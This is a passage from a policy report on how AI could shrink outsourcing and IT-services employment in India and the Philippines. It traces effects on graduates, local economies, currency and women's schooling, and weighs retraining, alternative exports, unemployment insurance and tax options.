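Myers and Mozur (2026), reporting for The New York Times, visited an engineering college near Delhi where 85 per cent of graduates used to have jobs when they finished, compared with 75 per cent in the past two years. When a British company trained nearly 100 of the college's students for ten days, about ten received offers. This is only one college, but the change has also reached India's most selective engineering colleges, the IITs. Business Standard's *Fewer software roles, new recruiters reshape IIT campus placements* (2026) reports fewer conventional software jobs there and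 more recruitment through internships, so counts of jobs offered during the placement season could exaggerate the decline.

Surveys of employers' plans can understate a fall in entry-level hiring. IANS's *Fresher hiring intent rises to 75 pc, AI skills gain prominence* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of IT employers planned to hire beginners in the second half of 2026, down from 81 per cent in the first. These percentages count employers rather than jobs, so a company that cut its intake from 10,000 to 1,000 would still count as planning to hire.

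Most of the graduates who lose these opportunities come from outside India's poorest groups. Kaibalyapati Mishra (2026), in *The Privilege of Exposure*, studied 83,000 employed graduates. Those from Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the official names for historically disadvantaged groups, were 0.24 to 0.37 standard deviations less exposed to AI than upper-caste graduates in the same district. This is partly because a quarter of Scheduled Caste graduates and a third of Scheduled Tribe graduates did farm or elementary work. But if IT companies hire fewer beginners, such graduates will find it harder to move into office jobs.

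### Landlords, shops, the state and the currency

A landlord cannot move an office block to another city. A lease protects the rent for a few years, after which the landlord has to find a new tenant or accept a lower rent. Bengaluru has many global capability centres (GCCs) that could use the space, but the Philippines has relatively few. The risk is greater in small places, where a departing employer may be hard to replace. Outsourcing firms have been opening offices in such places far from Manila, including Genpact's in Bohol.

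Local businesses lose sales when workers' pay falls. The average Philippine outsourcing worker earns about 440,000 pesos a year, based on the official survey. If a site with 1,000 workers closes and they used to spend half their pay nearby, local businesses lose up to 220 million pesos in annual sales. If they all find local work at half their old pay, the loss is 110 million pesos. A pay cut of that size is plausible for some workers, since Indian outsourcing jobs in the early 2000s paid about twice what similarly educated people earned elsewhere, according to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials.

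The Philippine treasury would lose little directly, because outsourcing firms with tax incentives provide less than 2 per cent of its revenue. Losing a quarter of that would reduce its revenue by less than half a per cent, though it would also lose some sales tax and some income tax from workers outside those firms. In India and its neighbours, income tax may be more exposed than employment. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* estimates that jobs exposed to AI make up 22 per cent of employment but 42 per cent of wage earnings. In about 70 per cent of those jobs, AI is more likely to help workers than replace them.

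The loss spreads most widely through the currency. If outsourcing brought in a quarter less than the $33.5 billion that the Philippine central bank projected for 2025, the country would earn about $8 billion less in foreign currency a year. Outsourcing firms would also spend less on imports and send less profit abroad, so the net loss would be roughly $5 billion to $7 billion. Unless other earnings or loans replaced it, the peso would tend to weaken, and people who never worked in a call centre would also pay more for fuel.

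A weaker peso would benefit families who receive money from relatives abroad. If the exchange rate moved from 50 to 55 pesos to the dollar, a monthly remittance of $300 would be worth 16,500 pesos instead of 15,000, though imported goods would cost more. A weaker peso also saves some outsourcing jobs by making Filipino workers cheaper for American clients, but it reduces the purchasing power of wages paid in pesos.

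### Who gains

Clients gain most of what exporters lose from lower prices. In the weak-response illustration, they pay $30 billion for Philippine services that would have cost $43 billion at the old prices. Their saving of about $13 billion exceeds the Philippines' $9.9 billion loss in revenue, so the world as a whole could gain. But most of the clients are American, and if they face strong competition, they may pass the saving on to their own customers, who are also mostly outside the Philippines. AI suppliers take a share too, and most of the leading ones are American or Chinese.

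More of the gain stays at home when local companies automate work for local clients. Myers and Mozur describe Hunar.AI, an Indian start-up that recruits staff, mostly for banks. It trained voice agents on recordings of its own employees' calls, and has since cut its recruiters from 65 to 45 while signing 70 clients. Its founder estimates the company has eliminated 1,000 jobs in human resources. Recruiters lose jobs, but Indian owners and banks share the savings, less whatever Hunar.AI pays for OpenAI products.

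### How long regions take to recover

*Long Run Effects of Trade Liberalization on Local Labor Markets* (2021) summarises economists' older view that local losses from trade would fade as affected workers moved to other industries, retired or died, while the gains would last.

In Brazil, regional losses from trade liberalization grew over time instead of fading. In the early 1990s the government cut average tariffs from 30.5 to 12.8 per cent, which exposed some regions to much more foreign competition than others. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics*, compared those regions over the following decades and found that the effect on regional earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after ten.

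They attribute this to workers' reluctance to move and the gradual loss of businesses. A factory owner facing new competition may keep using old machines but not replace them, so jobs disappear over many years. As firms close, those that remain lose nearby suppliers, customers and skilled workers, which makes the region less attractive to new employers.

Dix-Carneiro and Kovak find in *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics* that many people in the harder-hit regions stopped working in the first years and later found informal jobs without legal protection. The working-age population did not shrink in response. Employment had therefore partly recovered by the end of the period studied, but in worse jobs. Employment figures can miss this kind of loss, since an engineering graduate working as a delivery rider would also count as employed.

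The Brazilian results compare regions, so they do not show how much the country as a whole gained or lost. They also concern competition from imports, whereas outsourcing regions risk losing export customers. But in both cases regions lose demand for what they sell, and the tariff cuts were lasting, as a substitution shock would be.

Office workers have some advantages over Brazilian factory workers. Their skills are useful to many employers, and another business can use a call centre's desks and computers. Bengaluru and Manila are also large cities with varied economies. They are more like Chile's business centre than its mining north, and industry grew in the business centre after the nitrate collapse. Demand for tech workers outside India's IT industry suggests that some are already moving to other industries.

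Other differences could slow them down. Brazil's tariff cuts ended after a few years, whereas AI keeps improving and may reach the jobs that displaced workers retrain for. Competition for graduate jobs in India was also already fierce, since educated young people made up 65 per cent of the country's unemployed in 2022, according to an ILO report that Myers and Mozur cite.

Concern about status can also keep graduates from taking manual jobs. Myers and Mozur report that young graduates can now earn more making deliveries than they once could in entry-level tech jobs. Siddharth Srivastava of the staffing company Instawork told them that many graduates "can't see their socioeconomic strata doing a blue-collar job". The Week also describes stigma around manual work as an obstacle. Families who have paid for an engineering degree may prefer another year of job hunting, which is reasonable if hiring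 recovers but otherwise costly.

Experienced staff in Bengaluru and Manila will probably adjust faster than Brazil's regions did. New graduates and provincial towns with few other large employers are more likely to suffer losses that grow over time.

### Women's work, marriage and schooling

Outsourcing jobs also changed family decisions in India. Women held close to 45 per cent of these jobs in the industry's early years, according to J-PAL. From 2003 to 2006, the economist Robert Jensen sent recruiters to 80 randomly chosen villages, 50 to 150 kilometres from Delhi, to help young women get outsourcing jobs. Few people there had heard of the industry, so the visits had much the same effect as new jobs arriving.

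Jensen, in *Do Labor Market Opportunities Affect Young Women's Work and Family Decisions?*, reports that young women in the villages with recruiters were significantly less likely to marry or have children during the three years. More of them took jobs or continued their education, and they wanted fewer children and steadier careers. Jensen (2010), in *Economic Opportunities and Gender Differences in Human Capital*, found that girls in these villages were also more likely to be in school and had a higher body mass index, a sign that families were investing more in their health. Because the jobs went almost entirely to young, unmarried women, not mothers, Jensen attributes the girls' gains to better prospects rather than to mothers' higher incomes.

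Oster and Millett (2010), in *Do Call Centers Promote School Enrollment?*, found that a new IT-services centre raised the number of children in local schools by 5.7 per cent. The whole increase was in English-language schools. In a later version described by Chicago Booth, Oster and Millett (by then Millett Steinberg) called the effects "large but localized".

These gains could reverse if the jobs disappear, though neither researcher studied a place that had lost them. Women who have already finished school keep their education, and may still want more schooling for their daughters. But the studies suggest that families respond to the jobs they expect, and AI appears to be reducing the entry-level openings where village recruits would start. Live translation also makes English less valuable for call-centre work, which weakens one reason for choosing an English-language school. Reversals would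 probably be local, as the gains were, so national enrolment figures could easily fail to show them.

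## Choosing a policy response

A government that expects to lose outsourcing income can defend the industry, help it move into related work, build other exports, or protect people and public finances. These policies compete for limited money. The Philippine government wants to cut its deficit to 3.1 per cent of GDP by 2030 and its debt to below 60 per cent of GDP by 2029, according to the Department of Budget and Management's *2026 Budget at a Glance*. Since nobody knows how far AI will replace outsourcing, it makes sense to start with spending that would still be useful if the industry kept growing.

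### Defending the existing export

Governments usually defend an export by making it cheaper or better, or by requiring someone to buy it. The indigo planters' research, the COSACH rescue and India's compulsory jute packaging all failed to win back foreign buyers. Rubber growers succeeded by raising their yields, but they also had customers who still needed natural rubber.

The Philippines already supports outsourcing through its tax system. AMRO reports that 71 per cent of the country's 427 registered economic zones in 2024 were IT parks and centres. More subsidy would achieve little. The industry pays about 440,000 pesos a worker each year, or roughly 840 billion pesos in total, so a 5 per cent wage subsidy would cost 42 billion a year. Because pay is 44 per cent of revenue, the subsidy would let firms cut prices by only 2.2 per cent, which would matter little to a client who expects AI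 to save 25 or 30 per cent.

AMRO recommends cheaper electricity, better broadband and looser limits on foreign ownership. These are better value because other industries can benefit from them too. Lobbying against American onshoring rules also costs little. India's government policy institute, NITI Aayog, wants trade missions to Japan, Germany and the Middle East to help small firms find customers outside the United States. New markets would protect India against an American ban, but less so against AI, because a German bank can buy the same software as an American one.

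The clearest sign of a failing defence is that the government has to spend more each year to keep the same number of jobs.

### Moving into specialised services

IBPAP has lowered its targets for 2028. It now describes its strategy as a shift "from capacity to capability" and expects growth to come from global capability centres, health care and banking.

Specialised work brings in more revenue per worker than contact centres, but it employs only about 200,000 people. AMRO says contact centres provided 83 per cent of the industry's revenue and 89 per cent of its jobs in 2024. The other 11 per cent of workers therefore produced 17 per cent of revenue, or about two-thirds more each than contact-centre workers. To absorb the 440,000 workers who lose their jobs in the earlier weak-response illustration, specialised services would have to more than triple their workforce.

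Another option is supervising AI, where workers check a system's output and take over when it fails. Under Development, a blog on economic growth in poorer countries, describes Presto Automation, an American company that sold automated ordering to drive-through restaurants. Presto claimed that 95 per cent of orders needed no human help, but its regulatory filings showed that staff in the Philippines stepped in on more than 70 per cent.

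Demand for supervisors can therefore be much higher than AI companies admit. It may not last, because the companies can use each correction a supervisor makes to improve the system. Supervising the system also takes fewer people than the work it replaces. If one supervisor can oversee a system doing the work of ten agents, replacing 440,000 agents creates 44,000 supervising jobs.

Romero-Alcazar (2026) reports in *$1-M AI push targets higher-value outsourcing jobs* that the Philippine company Amihan Global Strategies is spending $1 million to train up to 2,000 AI engineers for the outsourcing industry. At that maximum, it would spend $500 per engineer and train the equivalent of about 0.1 per cent of the industry's workforce.

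### The Philippine training budget

The economist Elizabeth King told a Philippine policy conference in September that clerical jobs, among the most vulnerable to AI, are "exactly the jobs we have been investing in" (Newsbytes.PH, *PH urged to rethink workforce strategy as AI threatens clerical jobs*, 2026). Since 2025, the government has promised only a little money to retrain outsourcing workers.

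Malaya Business Insight's *IT-BPM to kickstart govt-approved P740M upskill plan in H2* (2025) reports a public commitment of 740 million pesos towards training 340,000 people over three years, including students and applicants who narrowly miss being hired. With no further funding, that would be about 2,200 pesos each, less than two days' pay for an average outsourcing worker. IBPAP said the money would jumpstart the training, so more may follow. But even if the government provided the same sum in each of the three years, the total would be only about 6,500 pesos per trainee.

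TESDA, the state training agency, spends far more on its other students. According to the Daily Tribune's *TESDA gets record P19B budget, targets up to 650,000 learners* (2026), it has 19 billion pesos for 600,000 to 650,000 learners in 2026. That is about 30,000 pesos each. Training 340,000 outsourcing workers at that rate would cost 10.2 billion pesos, roughly 0.15 per cent of one year's national budget.

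The programme has also been slow to start. It was due to begin in the second half of 2025, but in March 2026 *さらなるサービス高度化を狙うフィリピンIT-BPM産業の成長戦略* (柏原, 2026) listed the 740 million pesos under the 2026 budget and described the main scheme, Project UNLAD, as still being set up. TESDA normally takes seven to ten years to create or revise a certificate, so a certificate in supervising AI systems that it began designing today might not be ready until the mid-2030s.

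Courses designed by employers can start sooner. Twenty-four outsourcing companies had submitted more than 100 training programmes to TESDA by the end of 2025. But the first two companies to run such courses were contact centres training prospective recruits, so the early courses may not have been in the specialised fields that IBPAP wants to expand.

### India's roadmap

NITI Aayog wants India's technology services industry to earn $750 billion to $850 billion a year by 2035, up from about $265 billion. It expects the existing business to grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year if firms strengthen it. It also proposes expanding into AI agents, software products, data centres, research services and the Indian market, which together would add $100 billion to $120 billion. Even if everything went to plan, revenue would reach only $500 billion to $580 billion, leaving a shortfall about as large as the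 industry's current revenue.

Sales to Indian customers could keep people employed, much as Indian demand kept jute mills running, but they would not earn foreign currency.

The roadmap urges firms to aim for efficiency gains of at least 70 per cent. If this means using 70 per cent less labour for each task, the same workforce could do 3.3 times as much work. The industry could then meet the full revenue target at today's prices with about as many workers as it already has. India would need lower prices and much higher sales volumes to create many new jobs.

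NITI Aayog estimates that retraining and redeployment could protect about 1.5 million jobs. It acknowledges that India's training schemes operate separately and have little connection to hiring. Its proposed AI Talent Mission would offer short courses to move workers from declining jobs to growing ones, and would link funding to employment results. A national framework would track which jobs AI is changing. These recommendations are sensible, but they include no budget or number of trainees.

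The roadmap also calls for firms to spend 1 to 2 per cent of revenue on research. That is more than producers of many natural materials spent when synthetics were taking their markets, but far less than the leading AI companies spend.

### Whether retraining raises employment and pay

Training agencies often report how many graduates find work. PTV News' *TESDA champions upskilling initiatives, reforms in education sector* quotes TESDA's head as saying 85 to 95 per cent of people trained through employers are employable afterwards. But employers tend to train people they already want to hire. If 90 of 100 trainees find jobs and 85 would have found them anyway, the course has helped only five.

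Randomised trials measure that difference, and their results are much less impressive. *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (McKenzie, 2017) found that vocational training raised employment by about two percentage points on average. At that rate, a programme for 340,000 people would put 6,800 more of them in work. If the training cost 30,000 pesos a person, each additional job would cost 1.5 million pesos, which is nearly six years' pay at 60 per cent of the average outsourcing wage.

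Some programmes do far better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) examined American trials of courses that prepared low-paid workers for jobs in a particular industry. The organisers screened applicants, taught skills that local employers wanted and helped trainees find work. Earnings rose by at least 12 per cent in the year after training. However, these courses often cost thousands of dollars a person. Employers in those industries were also hiring, and outsourcing firms may not be during a substitution shock.

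This evidence supports the economist J.C. Punongbayan, who asks in The Straits Times what Filipino workers are supposed to "upskill into". Punongbayan wants public training tied to "demonstrated demand" and judged by whether trainees find jobs, keep them and earn more. Vacancies are the most obvious evidence of demand, but they can disappear before a course ends. Employers could show stronger commitment by paying part of the cost of training or guaranteeing trainees interviews.

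Measuring placement alone would also encourage colleges to pick the applicants most likely to find work anyway. When a course has too many qualified applicants, TESDA could assign places by lottery and compare the earnings of applicants who got a place with the earnings of those who did not. This would cost little and show whether the course raised earnings.

Punongbayan also calls for paid apprenticeships, because AI is taking over the simple tasks that beginners used to learn from. On their own, firms will probably offer too few. If 40 per cent of trained staff leave each year, an employer keeps only 36 per cent after two years, while competitors get the rest without paying to train them. That is a good reason for the government to share the cost or for all firms to pay into a common fund.

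### Looking for other exports

*Under Development* judges possible replacements by whether they bring in foreign currency, employ many people and let workers become more productive over time. Its figures are mostly second-hand, but the three tests are useful.

Data labelling, in which people mark up images or text to train AI, has been an unreliable source of income. In the Philippine city of Cagayan de Oro, pay per task halved after 2022 as the platform Remotasks moved projects to cheaper countries, and on some projects it fell from $10 to less than one cent. AI companies increasingly want doctors, lawyers and other specialists for this work.

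Tourism employs many people, but productivity in hotels and restaurants tends to grow slowly. Much of what tourists spend also leaves the country to pay for imported food and foreign-owned hotels, with estimates above half for some small islands. The Philippines currently spends more on foreign travel than it earns from visitors, so tourism would have to grow a lot before it made up for any of the foreign currency lost from outsourcing.

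Food exports can support many farm jobs, though at fairly low revenue per worker. Kenya's cut-flower industry, a comparable farm export, earns over $800 million a year and employs well over 100,000 people. That is at most about $8,000 a worker, compared with about $21,000 in Philippine outsourcing. Processing food raises its value but creates few jobs. For example, a planned freeze-drying plant in Madagascar would cost about $5 million and employ hundreds of people.

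A very large data centre employs only 100 to 200 people, so even 100 such centres would create no more than 20,000 jobs. Most data centres in poorer countries serve local customers, which can reduce imports of computing but brings in little new foreign currency. Electricity is another constraint. Ethiopia earned about $220 million in its best year from selling spare hydropower to bitcoin miners, then began ending the contracts when its own demand for electricity grew.

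Manufacturing has the best record on all three measures, and Bangladesh built a clothing industry after its jute exports declined. But manufacturing may employ fewer people in future. *The real choice confronting developing countries* (Venkatesan, 2026) describes garment factories that need 50 workers with AI tools instead of 500. Cheap renewable power could attract heavy industry, but a new iron plant in Namibia employs only dozens of people.

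*Under Development* considers labour migration the most promising option, especially for nurses and carers. According to research it cites, a worker from the median country studied earns about four times as much in the United States as an otherwise similar worker at home. But foreign governments can close this route suddenly. Britain recruited more than 220,000 care workers from abroad after 2022, then stopped accepting new overseas applicants in 2025 while the sector still had over 100,000 vacancies. The Philippines has promoted work abroad since 1974, but the money sent home has not produced rapid industrial growth.

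| Alternative | Foreign currency | Jobs | Rising productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data labelling | Some, at falling rates | Tens of thousands, insecure | Little for workers |
| Tourism | Good, after subtracting imports | Many | Slow |
| Processed food | Good | Many on farms, few in factories | Good, but farms then need fewer workers |
| Data centres | Usually little | Very few | Good, but owners keep most of the gain |
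| Manufacturing | Good | Many, but fewer with automation | Good |
| Labour migration | Very good | Many, abroad | Little at home |

New exports take years to build. The main costs are roads, power, ports and training, and some of these investments will fail. Two warning signs are an industry's sales growing only while its subsidies grow, and its imports rising almost as fast as its exports.

### The case that no single replacement is needed

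*Under Development* rejects most of these options as growth strategies because each fails at least one test. But a country can combine them. In the weak-response illustration, the Philippines loses 440,000 jobs and roughly $5 billion to $7 billion a year in net foreign currency. Remittances from nurses abroad could replace some of that currency, while farms and hotels could replace some of the jobs.

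Venkatesan, who sits on the board of the software company ServiceNow, goes further, arguing that developing countries can grow by giving AI tools to the farmers, shopkeepers and small manufacturers they already have. Venkatesan says that a farmer with a digital adviser can produce 30 per cent more on average, and that a vegetable seller can double her earnings in 18 months by using AI to decide what to stock. The article cites no studies for these figures, and a seller's gain may come partly from customers who used to buy from other sellers.

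The argument is stronger for jobs than for foreign currency. A more productive shop in Manila raises local incomes but does not earn the foreign currency needed to import oil. Better farm yields can help with both if they reduce food imports. A combination of smaller industries therefore looks more realistic than a single replacement for outsourcing, though the Philippines would still need some of these industries to sell abroad.

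### Protecting workers

Unlike Chile in the 1920s, the Philippines has unemployment insurance. Under a 2018 law, it pays half of a worker's insured salary for up to two months after an involuntary job loss, but only to people who have made at least 36 monthly contributions. This excludes new graduates who never find a first job and most recent recruits. Workers on floating status generally cannot claim because they are still formally employed.

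Other help is modest. The proposed 2026 budget allotted 11 billion pesos to TUPAD, the government's emergency employment scheme (Manila Bulletin's *TUPAD program set for P11B under 2026 budget* (2025)). TUPAD typically offers ten days of minimum-wage work, which pays less in total than an average outsourcing worker earns in a week. A new national plan to help workers adapt to technological change focuses on construction and transport (Human Resources Online's *Philippines approves roadmap to equip workers for digital and green economy shifts* (2026)).

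A more generous insurance scheme would be affordable if contributions started early. Half pay for six months would cost 110,000 pesos for an average outsourcing worker. If firms cut half of the 440,000 jobs through dismissals and the rest by not replacing people who leave, the benefits would cost about 24 billion pesos. Contributions from 1.9 million workers or their employers would cover this at about 0.6 per cent of pay over five years, compared with 2.9 per cent if the money had to be raised in a single year, when firms are already cutting costs.

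Unemployment insurance would not cover people looking for their first job, so they would need apprenticeships or help with the cost of moving to where employers are hiring. Benefits can discourage some people from taking another job quickly, though six months at half pay is unlikely to discourage many. The scheme would be failing if most people who lost work did not qualify, or if recipients used up their benefits and then took much worse jobs.

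### Currency reserves and taxes

The Philippine central bank can sell foreign-currency reserves to slow a fall in the peso. It had a little over $100 billion of reserves in 2025. Making up for a net loss of $6 billion a year would use $30 billion in five years without restoring any export earnings. Reserves are best used to give importers and borrowers time to adjust. If reserves keep falling and exports do not recover, the central bank is probably delaying a necessary fall in the peso.

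The government can also reduce the damage in advance by borrowing less in dollars. A $10 billion debt costs 500 billion pesos to repay at 50 pesos to the dollar, and 550 billion at 55.

Outsourcing contributes little directly to the Philippine budget, so the country needs a broader tax base mainly to pay for retraining and benefits, not to replace lost revenue. Higher taxes on a shrinking export industry would probably speed up its decline. Land and property taxes are harder to avoid by moving abroad, though landlords who rent to outsourcing firms may be losing tenants. Consumption taxes raise money more reliably but take a larger share of income from poor families than from rich ones.

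A 2024 Philippine law extended the 12 per cent value added tax to digital services that foreign companies sell to local customers, which should include AI subscriptions. The tax cannot apply when an American bank replaces agents in Manila with American AI, because that sale takes place entirely outside the Philippines.

### Sharing AI profits across borders

International tax proposals have the same problem. The best-developed one, Pillar One, negotiated through the OECD, would let countries tax a quarter of the largest multinationals' profits above 10 per cent of revenue, divided according to where their customers are. The United States withdrew its support in January 2025.

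Even if the plan took effect, it would do little for countries that lose outsourcing work, because it divides a company's taxable profit according to its sales in each country, regardless of how much work the country has lost to it. An AI company with revenue of $100 billion and profit of $30 billion would have $5 billion of that profit divided among countries. If 1 per cent of its sales were in the Philippines, the country could tax $50 million of the profit and would collect $12.5 million at a 25 per cent rate.

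*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes instead that AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if these become extremely large, for example more than 1 per cent of world output. That threshold is now over $1 trillion a year, so call centres could lose most of their work long before any company had to pay. Companies would also have to volunteer, and someone would have to decide which countries received the money.

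A government can get a small part of AI profits without a treaty by having its pension or investment funds buy shares in foreign technology companies. The shares would tend to rise in value if AI companies captured a lot of outsourcing revenue. But they could fall while jobs were disappearing, and a country with little to invest would gain little. None of these measures is a dependable source of money for the next few years.

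### Choosing for both growth and loss

In the earlier illustrations, outsourcing employment in the Philippines rises by 10 per cent if demand responds strongly and falls by 23 per cent if it responds weakly. The table compares the main policy measures in each case.

| Measure | If outsourcing grows | If it shrinks | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better hiring data | Shows which skills are scarce | Shows who is losing work | Now |
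| Employer-linked training and apprenticeships | Fill specialised jobs | Help some people change jobs | Now |
| Power, broadband and schools | Lower costs and better recruits | Support other industries | Now, because they take years |
| Other exports | Add to national income | Replace some dollars and jobs | Now, because they take years |
| Unemployment insurance | Pays few claims | Replaces part of lost pay | Before dismissals rise |
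| Emergency work and moving grants | Little used | Help people who lose jobs | Write the rules now, spend later |
| New call-centre parks and basic courses | Support expansion | Leave empty offices and outdated skills | Only if employers commit money |
| Wage subsidies for call centres | Pay mostly for jobs that would exist anyway | Barely narrow the price gap with AI | Avoid |

Suppose the government can spend 60 billion pesos over three years. A 5 per cent wage subsidy would use it all in about 17 months. The government could instead train 340,000 people at TESDA's usual cost (10 billion pesos), set aside enough for the unemployment benefits described above (24 billion) and spend the remaining 26 billion or so on infrastructure, schools and new exports. If outsourcing grew, most of the benefit fund would remain unspent and the other investments would still be useful.

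The training money should go out in stages, because courses that fail to raise employment or pay are a waste in either future. Emergency spending can wait for a clear signal. This could be a seasonally adjusted fall of a fifth in entry-level hiring for two quarters in a row, since headcount would change too late.

The Philippines does not yet collect good enough data for such a rule. *PH needs better data to track workers behind AI boom, says economist* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026) reports an economist's call for more detailed labour figures to show how AI is changing jobs. Social security records would be a cheap place to start. Employers already report contributions for each worker, so the government could count first jobs in outsourcing every month and look for people whose contributions stop while they are still officially employed.
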